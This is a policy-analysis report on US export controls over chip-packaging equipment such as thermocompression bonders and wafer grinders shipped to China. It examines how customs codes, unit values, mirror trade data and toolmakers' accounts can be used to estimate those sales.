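# What trade and company data show about exports of chip-packaging equipment to China

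## Packaging machines and the export controls since 2022

Chip manufacturing has two stages. In the front end, a factory uses lithography, etching and deposition tools to build circuits on a wafer, a round slice of silicon. In the back end, the chipmaker or a packaging subcontractor (an OSAT) thins the finished wafer, cuts it into separate chips called dies, connects the dies to one another or to a circuit board, and seals them in a protective case. This second stage is called packaging or assembly, and its machines are called back-end equipment. Test equipment, which checks whether the chips work, is a separate category.

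In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines needed to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, wrote those rules and has revised them repeatedly. Nearly all the machines it put on its lists are front-end equipment.

Packaging matters to AI because an AI accelerator, the type of processor that trains and runs large AI models, sits beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which are made of layers of ordinary DRAM. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Until December 2024, Chinese chip designers could buy HBM abroad, and Huawei got most of its supply from Samsung and its rivals. Now that those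 purchases are restricted, they need a domestic source, and making HBM requires machines that thin and stack dies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) also raises the possibility that firms will get around limits on the newest chips by grouping several older-generation chips in one package to get the performance of a newer one.

### From wafer to AI accelerator

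Details differ between manufacturers, but the order of work is roughly this.

1. An etching tool cuts deep, narrow holes into a DRAM wafer. Other front-end tools fill the holes with copper, which makes through-silicon vias (TSVs): vertical wires that will carry signals from one layer of the stack to the next.
2. A grinder removes silicon from the back of the wafer, taking it from about three-quarters of a millimetre down to a few hundredths. Grinding leaves the thickness slightly uneven, so another etching tool takes off the last of the silicon until the copper ends stick out. This is the "reveal etch".
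3. A dicing saw, with a diamond blade or a laser, cuts the wafer into dies.
4. A thermocompression (TC) bonder picks up a die, aligns it over the one below, and joins the two by pressing and heating the tiny solder bumps between them. It repeats this for eight, twelve or more layers. Some memory makers use the bonder only to fix the dies in position, and then melt all the joints together in an oven.
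5. A moulding press forces resin around the stack to protect it.
6. The finished HBM stacks and the processor go side by side onto an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries very dense wiring. A flip-chip bonder turns each chip face down so that the bumps on its face meet the pads beneath. For large processors, which warp when heated, a TC bonder may do the job instead. TSMC's version of this arrangement, CoWoS, is the one most AI chips use.
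7. After more moulding and cutting, a flip-chip bonder attaches the whole assembly to a substrate, the small circuit board that forms the base of the package.

A hybrid bonder can replace the TC bonder at some of these joints. It joins two polished surfaces copper to copper, without solder and at sub-micron accuracy. Besi's *Annual Report 2025* says the method offers faster data transfer, denser connections and lower energy use than flip-chip assembly. Besi sells hybrid bonders and so has an interest in the comparison, but the physical reasoning is sound enough, since shorter and finer joints carry more signals for less power. The report also describes the two methods as complementary, with the choice depending on size, accuracy, throughput and cost.

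Most packaging work is very different from this. In the oldest method, an ordinary die bonder glues or solders a single chip, face up, to a metal frame, and a wire bonder then runs hair-thin wires from the edge of the chip to the frame. Car electronics, chargers and household appliances contain many chips packaged this way. A wire bonder cannot build an HBM stack, because a stack has thousands of connections running through the middle of its dies. An ordinary die bonder is not accurate enough to align these connections. Besi says the most advanced, wafer-level assembly needs an accuracy of under one micron. Grinders, saws and moulding presses are harder to classify, since a grinder that thins wafers for HBM can also thin them for phone memory.

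### The makers and the size of the market

Four companies appear throughout this report. Hanmi Semiconductor, of South Korea, is best known for the TC bonders that memory makers use to stack HBM, and also sells machines that cut and sort finished packages. ASMPT, which is headquartered in Singapore and listed in Hong Kong, has the broadest range of the four, from wire bonders and ordinary die bonders to TC and hybrid bonders.

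Disco, of Japan, makes grinders and dicing saws, and the wheels and blades that wear out in them. Besi, of the Netherlands, sold €591.3 million of equipment and services in 2025. About 80% came from die attach (placing and joining chips), which includes flip-chip, TC and hybrid bonders. Moulding presses and cutting machines brought in another 17%, and plating systems the rest. The customers Besi names include TSMC, Intel, Nvidia and three of the largest Chinese packaging subcontractors, JCET, Tongfu and Huatian.

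Assembly equipment accounted for only about $5.1 billion of the $136 billion spent on chipmaking equipment in 2025, or about 4%, according to TechInsights, a research firm whose figures Besi reproduces. Front-end tools accounted for $119.2 billion and test equipment for $11.5 billion. The assembly figure depends on which equipment is counted. Besi's diagram starts the assembly process with dicing and omits grinding, so the figure may exclude some of what Disco sells. Besi also notes that chipmakers now use hybrid and TC bonding in front-end manufacturing, which makes the line between assembly and front-end equipment less clear.

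A few hundred million dollars' worth of bonders would hardly show in the totals for Chinese equipment imports, yet it could equip a substantial amount of HBM capacity.

### What the US rules cover

US export controls work in several ways at once, and a machine can escape one rule and fall under another.

An item list gives each controlled type of machine a code and a technical description. Machines under the most sensitive codes, such as 3B001, need a licence for shipment to China whoever the buyer is. Under an end-use rule, if the exporter knows or has reason to know that the buyer's factory makes advanced chips, even a machine that could go freely to other factories needs a licence. An end-user rule applies to companies on the Entity List. Foreign-direct-product rules extend US authority to machines built abroad if their makers used US technology or if the machines contain chips made with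 US tools.

The table sets out the US rules by date.

| Date | Packaging tools on the item list for all of China | Rules that depend on the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | None; the new entry covers front-end tools | Licence needed for equipment going to facilities that make advanced chips, with no written exemption for packaging |
| October 2023 | None | Same rule, now with a written exclusion for most assembly, test and packaging steps |
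| December 2024 | Etching tools for TSVs and for the reveal etch. HBM itself also joins the list | Wider licence rules, reaching foreign-made machines, for 16 companies marked "footnote 5". New definition of advanced DRAM takes in stacked memory |
| January 2025 | No new packaging tools | Foreign-made-product rule extends to any facility that makes advanced logic chips or DRAM. The DRAM definition gains a TSV count |
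| Late 2026 | No known addition of bonders, grinders, saws or presses | Rules on equipment sub-systems planned |

The October 2022 end-use rule applied to more equipment than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted. It required a licence for machines intended for producing chips at a covered facility. A supplier of test equipment complained that this included its products even though they had no effect on how advanced the chips were. BIS (2023) agreed. Following guidance it had posted in January 2023, it added an exclusion to the rule, so packaging, assembling or testing a chip no longer counts as "production" if the work leaves the chip's technology level unchanged. Exporters who are unsure whether a step qualifies can ask BIS for an opinion.

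BIS confirmed in the same document that tools under 3B991 and 3B992, two broad codes for less sensitive equipment, generally needed no licence for export to China. The item list therefore did not stop a company from shipping a TC bonder to a Chinese packaging firm in 2023, and the end-use rule probably did not either.

### December 2024: the etchers but not the bonders

Published summaries of the next big revision can mislead readers into thinking that it added bonders to the list. CSIS describes new China-wide restrictions on equipment for "HBM, DRAM, and advanced packaging", and the Congressional Research Service uses similar words.

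They had not, on the evidence of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which goes through the list changes one by one. Two of the machines it adds are for packaging, and both are etching tools:

- Entry 3B001.c.4 covers tools designed to etch TSVs at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 microns a minute and with less than 2% unevenness. BIS chose the depth ratio to catch the vias in advanced packages and leave older processes alone.
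- Entry 3B001.c.3 covers tools for the reveal etch that can measure when to stop and can correct for the uneven thickness that grinding leaves behind.

BIS also added design software for packages that combine several chips. Its account of the changes mentions grinding as a cause of uneven wafers, but does not list grinders, dicing saws, TC or hybrid bonders, flip-chip bonders or moulding presses. Across the seven steps above, the China-wide list now covers the etching at the start but none of the back-end machines used after it.

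BIS did restrict the product, requiring a licence for any HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded that threshold. An exception covers HBM below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre that is being shipped to a packaging site. If a Chinese firm owns the site, it must return the packaged chips to the exporter, which counts the HBM units inside. If the count differs from the number shipped by more than 1%, the exporter cannot make further shipments until it resolves the discrepancy. If it cannot resolve the discrepancy, it must report it to BIS within 60 days.

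### When stacking counts as making an advanced chip

The change that most affects bonders may be the December 2024 redefinition of "advanced-node" DRAM, although it mentions no machines. The end-use rule applies to facilities that make advanced-node chips. For DRAM, BIS used to define these by the size of the features on the die, but it came to see that a manufacturer could greatly increase memory density by stacking dies without meeting the definition. It therefore switched to a measure that includes stacking, the capacity of the whole stack or package divided by its footprint.

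If one die holds *d* gigabits per square millimetre, a stack of *n* dies holds about *n × d* over the same area. A hypothetical die with a density of 0.15 falls below the threshold, which BIS first set at 0.288 and lowered to 0.20 in January 2025. A stack of two such dies has a density of 0.30, which is above both thresholds. In an eight-layer stack, each die needs a density of only 0.025 to reach the lower threshold, so any commercially viable HBM will exceed it.

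The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) then added another test to the definition, more than 3,000 through-silicon vias (TSVs) per die, to avoid leaving anything out.

This fits poorly with the 2023 exclusion. If stacking turns plain DRAM into an advanced chip, it would seem to "alter the technology level", and the exclusion would no longer cover a bonder for HBM. That looks like the natural reading, but BIS did not state it in either preamble. An exporter could argue that bonding leaves each die unchanged.

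BIS also treats each building as a separate facility unless buildings are connected so that production can run across them. The controls therefore cover a stacking plant on its own site only if stacking itself counts as production of the advanced chip, which is the same question as before.

### Machines from outside the United States

More fundamentally, the end-use rule applies only to goods under US jurisdiction. None of the four companies is American. A bonder built in Korea or the Netherlands is subject to US rules only if it has enough US content or a foreign-direct-product rule covers it.

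BIS created two such rules in December 2024. One covers the most advanced listed tools going anywhere in China, so it does not apply to bonders. The other covers a far longer list of equipment going to the footnote 5 companies, which BIS links to advanced chip production. Since January 2025 it has also covered equipment on that list going to any facility that makes advanced logic chips or DRAM. The longer list includes 3B991. In mid-2026 this code still carried only the lightest type of control, for anti-terrorism reasons, according to *Classification Details*, an online copy of the US list. The entry covers only machines that match one of its descriptions, and exporters have to determine whether a particular TC bonder does.

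Suppose that it does match. The answer then depends on where the machine ships from and where its maker has its headquarters, as the Bureau of Industry and Security set out the licence requirements in December 2024:

- Japan and the Netherlands are on a list of 33 exempt countries, so Disco and Besi need no US licence for shipments from home. Besi also operates in Malaysia, which is not exempt. From there a Dutch-owned firm needs a licence only for equipment in the code 3B993, which contains front-end tools.
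- South Korea is not exempt, as CSIS points out, and Korean makers of advanced front-end tools feel the full effect. But it belongs to a group of partner countries from which, again, only 3B993 equipment needs a licence under the footnote 5 rule. Hanmi's bonders appear to fall outside it.
- Singapore is in neither group. A company with its headquarters there needs a licence for the longer list, 3B991 included. Of the four, ASMPT looks the most exposed.

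So the rule with the broadest scope on paper would apply to one of the four companies, for sales to some buyers, if its machines fit a description in a residual code. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea also have their own control lists, which can restrict their companies' exports regardless of US rules.

The controls also depend on what exporters know. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the firm leading China's effort to make HBM, was still not on the Entity List in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. A supplier to CXMT therefore has to judge for itself whether the plant it is supplying makes advanced DRAM. People in the industry told CSIS that several Chinese chipmakers had deceived exporters to obtain US equipment through shell companies and partner firms. Some buyers have probably tried the same with bonders.

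### Changes in 2026

Most of the US changes reported for 2026 concern chips. In January, BIS began to consider licences for some AI chips case by case, provided the same chips were already on sale in the United States, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). At the same time, the White House announced a 25% tariff on a narrow group of semiconductors. Neither the licensing change nor the tariff affects packaging machines.

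Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* reports that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for closing loopholes in the controls on sub-systems, the major components inside chipmaking machines, and that BIS planned to put the plan's export provisions into effect by the end of the 2026 fiscal year. Tighter controls on sub-systems would mainly hurt Chinese firms that build their own tools, and would not by themselves stop the sale of a complete bonder. The late-2026 row of the table is less certain than the rows above it because it is based on these law firms' accounts of US policy, while the earlier rows are based on the text of the rules.

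For most of the period since October 2022, a Chinese company could buy most of the machines used in the seven steps without anyone needing a US licence. Whether that amounts to a control gap depends partly on what the controls were meant to prevent. Because these sales needed no licence, the US government has no record of approvals and refusals from which to count the machines. Any estimate of how much uncontrolled equipment reached China therefore has to rely on customs declarations and the toolmakers' own accounts, which were compiled for other purposes.

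## What customs records count

When a machine crosses a border, the exporter and the importer each file a customs declaration in their own country. Statistical offices add up the declarations by month, remove the company names and publish the totals. Each published record gives only the period, the reporting country, the partner country, the direction of trade, a commodity code, a value, and a weight or number of units. For example, UN Comtrade (2025), the United Nations' trade database, shows that China reported exporting $4.73 billion of hot-rolled steel (code 7208) to Vietnam in 2024. The steel weighed about 9 million tonnes, so its average value was $525 a tonne.

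Customs records work well for steel, because one tonne is much like another, but badly for packaging machines. The public record leaves out the model, the buyer and the intended use, and the same customs code may cover both a TC bonder and a robot that carries wafers around a factory. But the data cover every seller and come out quickly. For example, Dai, Li and Hwang (2026) analysed Korean equipment imports for May 2026 in *全球半导体行业:韩国半导体设备进口跟踪月报(2026年5月)*, using data the customs service had released on 15 June.

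### Where packaging machines fall in the code

The first six digits of an HS code mean the same thing in every country, and governments add further digits for their own purposes. Korea's codes have ten digits. China's have eight, of which the last two are national, as the State Council Tariff Commission's *中华人民共和国进出口税则（草案）* (2023) explains.

Chipmaking machines have their own heading, 8486, with five subheadings:

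- 8486.10 covers machines for making wafers, or the silicon cylinders (boules) that wafer makers slice them from.
- 8486.20 covers machines for making chips and other semiconductor devices. Lithography, etching and deposition tools go here.
- 8486.30 covers machines for making flat-panel displays.
- 8486.40 is a mixed group. The UN Statistics Division's *Classification Detail* defines it as machines for making or repairing masks (the patterned plates used in lithography), for assembling chips, and for lifting and handling the goods of heading 8486.
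- 8486.90 covers parts and accessories.

Test and inspection equipment mostly falls under separate codes in chapter 90.

Bonders and moulding presses belong in 8486.40 because they assemble chips. Hanmi's shipping documents also use this code. ImportGenius' *Hanmi Semiconductor Co.,Ltd*, a page in a database of US shipping records, lists a 14,375-kilogram consignment that arrived from South Korea in June 2026 as "Die Attach Apparatus HS 8486.40". That description would fit a TC bonder or a much simpler machine, even when the exporter is known.

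Grinders and dicing saws are harder to classify. Both work on a wafer before assembly starts, so 8486.40 is a poor fit. An exporter could put a grinder under 8486.10, as a machine that shapes wafers, or under 8486.20, as a machine that turns a wafer with circuits on it into chips. Much the same is true of a saw. The wording of the subheadings doesn't settle which one applies, so an exporter would need a customs ruling on the particular machine. These tools are unlikely to be counted as ordinary machine tools, though. The machine-tool headings fall between 8425 and 8480, and a note in the US tariff, published by the US International Trade Commission (USITC), says that a machine that fits both 8486 and a heading in that range normally goes to 8486.

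A search limited to customs code 8486.40 probably misses most of what Disco sells. If Disco's grinders are in 8486.10, they are counted with crystal growers and wafer polishers. World trade under that code came to $4.2 billion in 2023, and Japan was the largest exporter with $1.86 billion, according to *machines and apparatus of a kind used solely or principally*, a page on the trade-data website OEC. If the grinders are in 8486.20, they are counted with lithography machines, on which China spent $7.6 billion in the first ten months of 2025.

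### What the national digits separate

China's extra digits distinguish some types of packaging equipment. Moulding machines have the code 8486.40.21 and wire bonders have 8486.40.22. Other equipment mainly or solely for assembling and packaging chips goes into 8486.40.29, according to Treayo, an online tariff database. TC bonders, hybrid bonders, flip-chip bonders and ordinary die bonders would all naturally fall under that code.

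Korea has dozens of codes under 8486, and two of them fit a TC bonder. Treayo lists 8486.40.2010 as covering "die attach apparatus, tape automated bonders, and wire bonders", and 8486.40.2080 as covering machines "for bonding semiconductor die" along with some washing equipment. A change in one code might only mean that an exporter had switched to the other, so a count of Korean bonders should combine both.

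| Customs territory | Likely code for a TC bonder | What else is in the code |
|---|---|---|
| China | 8486.40.29 | Die, flip-chip and hybrid bonders, and other assembly machines. Wire bonders and moulding machines are separate |
| South Korea | 8486.40.2010 or 8486.40.2080 | Wire bonders and other die-attach machines in the first, washing equipment in the second |
| Japan | 8486.40-000 | Everything in the subheading, including mask and handling equipment |
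| Singapore, Malaysia and other ASEAN members | 8486.40.20 | Wire bonders, encapsulation equipment, wafer transport and storage |
| United States | 8486.40.00.20 | All other assembly machines. Mask and handling equipment is separate |

The Japanese row follows *HS Code8486.40*, an entry in kanzei.or.jp's online guide to Japan's tariff. The ASEAN row follows the regional code as listed on the Myanmar Trade Portal, and the US row follows Treayo.

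Only China's schedule separates TC bonders from wire bonders. None of these schedules separates TC bonders from ordinary die bonders, which is the distinction that matters for judging HBM capacity.

### China's imports of packaging machines

Several compilers publish figures for packaging machines, but they count different things. OEC's *848640 (Harmonized System 2007 for 6-digit)* gives national totals for the subheading. *全球半导体:中国半导体设备进口追踪报告* (Scemama, Arya and colleagues, 2025), a report for Bank of America's clients, sorts China's monthly customs data into categories, including assembly and packaging. Moji Customs' *門司税関管内における半導体等製造装置の輸出について* (2025) breaks down exports from a group of ports in western Japan by code, destination and weight. *Chipbook* (2026), a monthly set of charts from the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracks the number of wire bonders.

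| Period | Trade flow | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2024 | Moji district's exports to all countries, 8486.40 | ¥26.1 billion, ¥40.0 billion, ¥43.4 billion, ¥35.3 billion | Moji Customs |
| 2023 | China's imports from all countries, 8486.40 | $3.34 billion | OEC |
| 2023 | Exports to all countries, 8486.40 | Singapore $3.16 billion, Japan $1.74 billion, South Korea $796 million, Malaysia $786 million | OEC |
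| 2024 | Moji district's exports to China, 8486.40 | ¥12.3 billion (about $82 million), 579 tonnes | Moji Customs |
| January to October 2024 | China's imports, assembly and packaging | About $3.6 billion, worked back from the 2025 figure | Scemama and colleagues |
| January to October 2025 | China's imports, assembly and packaging | $3.7 billion, up 4% | Scemama and colleagues |
| January to April 2026 | China's imports of wire bonders | Units up 93% on a year earlier | SemiAnalysis |

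The national export figures for Singapore, Japan, Korea and Malaysia include exports to all destinations, so each is only an upper limit on what that country sent to China under the code. The rows for 2023 and 2025 do not form a single series, because the bank's category may not match 8486.40 exactly.

With those cautions, China seems to import between $3 billion and $5 billion of assembly, packaging and related machines a year. Its imports in the first ten months of 2025 were $3.7 billion, or 73% of the $5.1 billion that the whole world spent on assembly equipment that year, according to Besi's annual report. Chinese buyers can't plausibly have taken that much of the market, given what chipmakers in Taiwan and Korea were spending on packaging. More likely, the customs category is much wider than what market researchers call assembly equipment. It probably includes handling robots, mask equipment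 and second-hand machines. As an estimate of China's imports of new bonders, presses and similar machines, $3.7 billion is therefore too high, perhaps by a factor of two or more.

The growth rate is slightly more informative than the level. SEMI, the equipment industry's association, reported that worldwide sales of assembly and packaging equipment rose 21% in 2025, mostly because of demand for advanced packaging. China's imports of such equipment grew 4% in the first ten months of the year. That total shows no sign of a surge in Chinese purchases of foreign HBM equipment, although TC bonders could have replaced ordinary machines without changing it.

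The 2026 figure reflects trade in ordinary machines. SemiAnalysis attributes the jump in wire bonders to Chinese subcontractors building mainstream assembly capacity while the big foreign ones, ASE and Amkor, concentrate on advanced work. Wire bonders have their own code in Chinese customs data, so an analyst can subtract them from the total. Korean or Japanese export data would not distinguish this jump from a jump in TC bonders.

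### Totals for all chipmaking equipment

Totals for all equipment are easier to find, but they depend heavily on which customs codes are counted. David and Stewart (2024), in *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, put China's imports at $42.5 billion in 2023, up from $35 billion to $39 billion in each of the previous two years. Their total covers codes 8486.10, .20, .40 and .90, plus two codes for test and inspection equipment. They warn that some of these codes also include machines for making solar panels. A later note from their think tank, Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026), puts imports at $51.1 billion in 2025, up 4%, which implies about $49 billion in 2024. TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025) also uses Chinese customs data but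 puts the 2024 total at $47.1 billion.

A $2 billion difference is tolerable on a total that size, but the differences for single countries are worse. Silverado's note says the United States supplied 9% of China's imports in 2025, or about $4.6 billion. Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain shift* gives about $2 billion for the same year, using data from the same customs service. Nikkei also calls the $5.7 billion that China imported from Singapore in 2025 a record, but David and Stewart counted $6.9 billion for 2023.

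Nikkei does not list its codes, but a narrower selection would explain both gaps. David and Stewart found that US suppliers led in parts and were among the largest in optical inspection equipment, so leaving out the codes for those products would cut the American figure sharply. A claim that chip-tool imports from a country have doubled or halved is hard to interpret without knowing which codes it covers.

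### What unit values can show

The unit value, which is value divided by quantity, is the only clue in a customs record to the kind of machine shipped under a broad code. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary die bonder costs $100,000 and a TC bonder costs $1 million. A shipment of 100 machines would then average $190,000 per machine if 10 were TC bonders and $280,000 if 20 were.

The calculation also runs backwards. Let *h* be the price of the expensive machine, *l* the price of the cheap one and *u* the unit value in the customs data. The share of expensive machines is then

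*s* = (*u* − *l*) / (*h* − *l*)

With *u* at $280,000, this gives 20%. The share falls to 15% if the ordinary machines cost $150,000 each and rises to 24% if they cost $50,000. A real customs code also contains more than two kinds of machine. The formula is more reliable for setting an upper limit. If none of the expensive machines sells for less than *h*, they cannot make up more than *u*/*h* of the units, which is 28% here, whatever the ordinary machines cost. A low unit value can therefore rule out a large share of TC bonders, but a high one is not proof that the share is large.

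A rising unit value is even weaker evidence, because things other than better machines, such as a weak yen, can push it up. Moji Customs reports that Japan's exports under the whole of heading 8486 were worth ¥22,030 a kilogram in 2021 and ¥31,546 in 2024, a rise of 43%. It attributes a similar rise in its own district to higher-performance machines and a weak yen. At the exchange rates it gives, ¥109.41 and ¥150.97 to the dollar, the national figure rose only about 4%, from $201 to $209 a kilogram. For 8486.40 alone, the unit value of exports from the Moji district to all countries rose 33% in yen but fell about 4% in dollars. The 33% rise is therefore not a measure of how much packaging machines improved, although how much of it was purely currency depends on whether the contracts were in dollars or yen, which the data do not show.

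Export value per unit can also rise because prices rise across a whole market. SemiAnalysis estimates the output of particular Chinese memory factories from export data for their locations. In April 2026, exports from the places where CXMT has factories were up 776% in value from a year earlier but only 39% in units, so the value per unit had risen more than sixfold. Memory prices had soared over that year, and the value per unit from SK hynix's plant in Wuxi had roughly quadrupled too, so CXMT's increase isn't evidence of a similar improvement in its chips.

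Japan and several other exporters publish the weight of shipments instead of the number of machines, and value per kilogram is a poor guide to how advanced the equipment is. In 2024, goods under 8486.40 leaving the Moji district were worth about ¥21,300 a kilogram if bound for China and about ¥15,900 if bound for Taiwan. The difference probably reflects different mixtures of bonders, handling machines and heavy frames, rather than China buying more advanced packaging equipment than Taiwan, the home of TSMC.

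### Comparing the two sides of the same trade

China's record of its imports from Japan and Japan's record of its exports to China describe the same machines, so in principle they should match. Analysts call the two sets mirror data and use the differences to find errors and detours. David and Stewart made the comparison for all chipmaking equipment in 2023, in billions of dollars:

| Supplier | China's recorded imports | Supplier's recorded exports to China | Difference |
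|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 11.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Netherlands | 7.5 | 6.8 | +0.7 |
| Singapore | 6.9 | 9.0 | −2.1 |
| United States | 5.9 | 5.3 | +0.6 |
| South Korea | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Malaysia | 2.0 | 0.7 | +1.3 |
| Taiwan | 1.9 | 1.3 | +0.6 |
| Hong Kong | Under 0.7 | 2.4 | At least −1.7 |
| All suppliers | 42.5 | 42.3 | +0.2 |

The totals agree to within half a percent, but the figures for Malaysia differ almost threefold, mostly because the two sides identify the partner country differently.

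China's customs service attributes an import to the country where the machine originated, while an exporting country reports all shipments that leave its territory, including re-exports. If a toolmaker builds a machine in Malaysia, sends it to a warehouse in Singapore and then ships it to Shanghai, China records an import from Malaysia, Singapore records an export to China, and Malaysia may record only an export to Singapore. Re-exports also explain why Hong Kong, which makes almost no chip tools, reported $2.4 billion of exports to the mainland. David and Stewart conclude that some of the Singapore and Hong Kong exports are likely re-exports, and the trade totals support that conclusion. Singapore and Hong Kong together reported at least $3.8 billion more in exports to China than China recorded from them. China recorded about $3.9 billion more from the Netherlands, the United States, Malaysia,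 Taiwan, Germany and Israel than they reported. Rerouting on this scale would produce these nearly matching gaps, although the totals do not trace individual machines.

Freight and insurance should make China's import figures slightly higher than its partners' export figures. The World Bank's *China Trade* shows that China values its imports CIF, meaning with the cost of shipping and insurance included. Exporting countries generally use FOB values, which leave those costs out. If shipping and insurance added 2%, Japan's $11.1 billion would appear in China's records as $11.3 billion. The two sides reported the same amount to the nearest $0.1 billion, so either the real cost was lower or some other difference cancelled it out.

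Differences in when countries record a shipment affect monthly figures much more than annual ones. A machine that leaves Rotterdam in December may count as a Dutch export for one year and a Chinese import for the next. Monthly imports of packaging equipment are also erratic. Scemama and colleagues found that they fell 30% from September to October 2025, to $341 million. A change of that size, about $146 million, is more than enough to hide a large order of bonders or be mistaken for one. A three-month average removes some of this noise.

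Bonded zones, where companies can store or process imported goods without paying duty, cause another mismatch. Countries may count a machine at different points, either when it enters such a zone or only when it leaves for a factory. When goods leave China and come back, China's statistics also count them as imports from China. David and Stewart found $244 million of these re-imports in their 2023 data, a trivial share of the total but about the value of a large order of advanced bonders.

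Some data are missing. If only one or two companies in a country export under a code, publishing the figure would reveal their sales, so the statistical office may suppress it or move it to a less specific category. This is more likely with a specialised bonder than with chip equipment as a whole. Some countries also report late, and David and Stewart's export figures include only those that had filed by 21 March 2024.

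For packaging machines, China's own import figures are the better starting point, though their breakdown by country should be read with caution. Singapore is both the largest exporter under 8486.40 and the largest source of mismatch in the table, so adding up exporters' figures risks counting some machines twice. The partner country also may not be the toolmaker's home country. Nikkei compares China's $2 billion of direct imports from the United States with nearly $19 billion of China revenue at the three largest US toolmakers. An analyst it interviewed attributed the growth in imports from Southeast Asia mainly to American firms' factories there. Similarly, a bonder from Besi's Malaysian plant would count as Malaysian, and one that a foreign company builds inside China would not appear in the import figures.

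### Using one district to follow one company

Investors partly work around the missing company names by using regional data. Korea publishes exports by region as well as by product code, and Hanmi makes its bonders in Incheon, so exports from Incheon under the bonder codes should track Hanmi's foreign shipments weeks before the company reports its results. The exports to China would seem to show how many bonders Hanmi is sending there. SemiAnalysis uses the same idea in its trackers for the memory makers CXMT and YMTC and for SK hynix's Wuxi plant.

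The method has some merit because Hanmi is large relative to its customs code. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Achieves Record High Performance Since Establishment* reports 2024 sales of 558.9 billion won, or about $410 million at that year's average exchange rate. That is half of what all Korean companies exported worldwide under 8486.40 in 2023. Within a single district, Hanmi could account for most of the exports under that code.

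Hanmi's sales are hard to compare with exports because they include machines that never leave Korea, and its best-known customer, SK hynix, is Korean. *TC본더 장비 24년이 시작* (2023), an analyst's note on Hanmi, describes two orders that SK hynix placed in September 2023 for HBM bonders and other equipment, worth 59.6 billion and 41.6 billion won. It forecasts that Hanmi would book both as 2024 sales. Together they equal 18% of Hanmi's total sales that year. The machines would not appear in the export data unless SK hynix sent them abroad, and any other domestic orders would widen the gap, so an export proxy for 2024 that matched Hanmi's reported sales would have done so only by coincidence.

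Hanmi's sales growth doesn't show how fast its exports grew either. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Achieves Record-High Sales in 2025* reports that sales rose about 3% in 2025, to 576.7 billion won. Exports could have risen far more than that if foreign buyers had replaced SK hynix, or fallen if SK hynix had replaced foreign buyers. Revenue can also lag behind orders and shipments. The two SK hynix contracts ran until April 2024, some seven months after the orders, and a toolmaker may recognise revenue only once the customer has accepted a machine, well after it has shipped.

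The filter's usefulness also depends on what "Incheon" means in the data. If it means the region where the exporter is based, the filter does roughly what investors want. If it means the customs office that cleared the goods, the filter covers whatever leaves through Incheon airport, Korea's main air-cargo hub, including other companies' machines from all over the country. In Japan, for example, Shimonoseki ranks second for exports of chipmaking equipment, behind only Narita airport. Moji Customs attributes this to regular ferries to Korea and China with short crossings and dependable timetables, so Shimonoseki's exports are a poor measure of what local factories produce.

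Chinese import data also may not show where equipment is installed. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) finds equipment imports concentrating in Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing and takes this as a sign of where factories are expanding. That is reasonable for the large chipmaking clusters, but an importer may be registered in one province and install the machine in another.

The district data can suggest whether Hanmi's foreign shipments are rising or falling, preferably when read over several months. They can't show how much the company sells. Even if they perfectly isolated Hanmi's shipments to China, they would still combine TC bonders with the company's other machines under the same code.

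### Used machines

Second-hand equipment makes customs records even harder to compare with company accounts. Customs officials record a used die bonder under the same HS code as a new one, but at its lower resale price. If a dealer buys one from a closed factory in Malaysia and sells it to a subcontractor in Jiangsu, China records an import, but the toolmaker that built it ten years earlier records no revenue, except perhaps some later income from parts and repairs. China also records an import when a chipmaker moves machines from its own plant abroad to one in China, even though no sale took place.

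These used machines inflate the customs total relative to toolmakers' revenue, by an amount that can't be determined from the codes. They also distort unit values. If Chinese subcontractors stopped buying old die bonders and kept buying the same number of new ones, the average value per machine under code 8486.40.29 would rise, as it would if they had started buying TC bonders.

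## What toolmakers' accounts record

Listed companies must publish their sales, usually broken down by country. Toolmakers' accounts therefore include the seller's name, which customs records omit, and exclude old machines that dealers resell. An independent auditor also checks the annual figures. However, each toolmaker uses its own rule to decide which sales count as *China revenue*, so the figure can include machines that never went to China and omit some that did.

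### How a sale comes to count as Chinese

The international accounting standard IFRS 8 requires a company to report revenue from a foreign country separately if the amount is material, and to disclose how it assigned revenue to countries. The standard doesn't prescribe a method, so a toolmaker can use the invoice address, the customer's location, or the place where it delivers the machine.

For most sales, the choice of method makes no difference. If a Chinese subcontractor buys a bonder for its factory in Jiangsu, the sale counts as Chinese under every method. The results can differ when the buyer operates in several countries. Suppose an American chipmaker orders a bonder for its packaging plant in Chengdu and the head office pays. The sale is American by invoice address but Chinese by delivery site. It could be either by customer location, depending on whether "customer" means the company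 or the factory. Using the invoice address can also inflate China revenue. Tongfu, one of the big Chinese subcontractors, has a plant in Malaysia, and if its Chinese head office pays for a machine that goes there, the sale is counted as Chinese.

Revenue broken down by delivery site would match import statistics best, but neither Besi nor ASMPT describes its figures that way. Besi breaks down its revenue as "billed to customers". In the same annual report, it puts the share of revenue from Asian "customer locations" at 76% for 2025, and the Asian lines of the billing table add up to 76.0%. The 2024 figures also match, at 67.0%. Besi therefore seems to treat a customer's billing address as its location.

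Besi billed €86.2 million to customers in the United States in 2025, but it says its revenue comes mainly from shipments to factories in Asia, including those of North American companies. Some of the machines billed to American customers may therefore be in China, but the billing table does not show how many.

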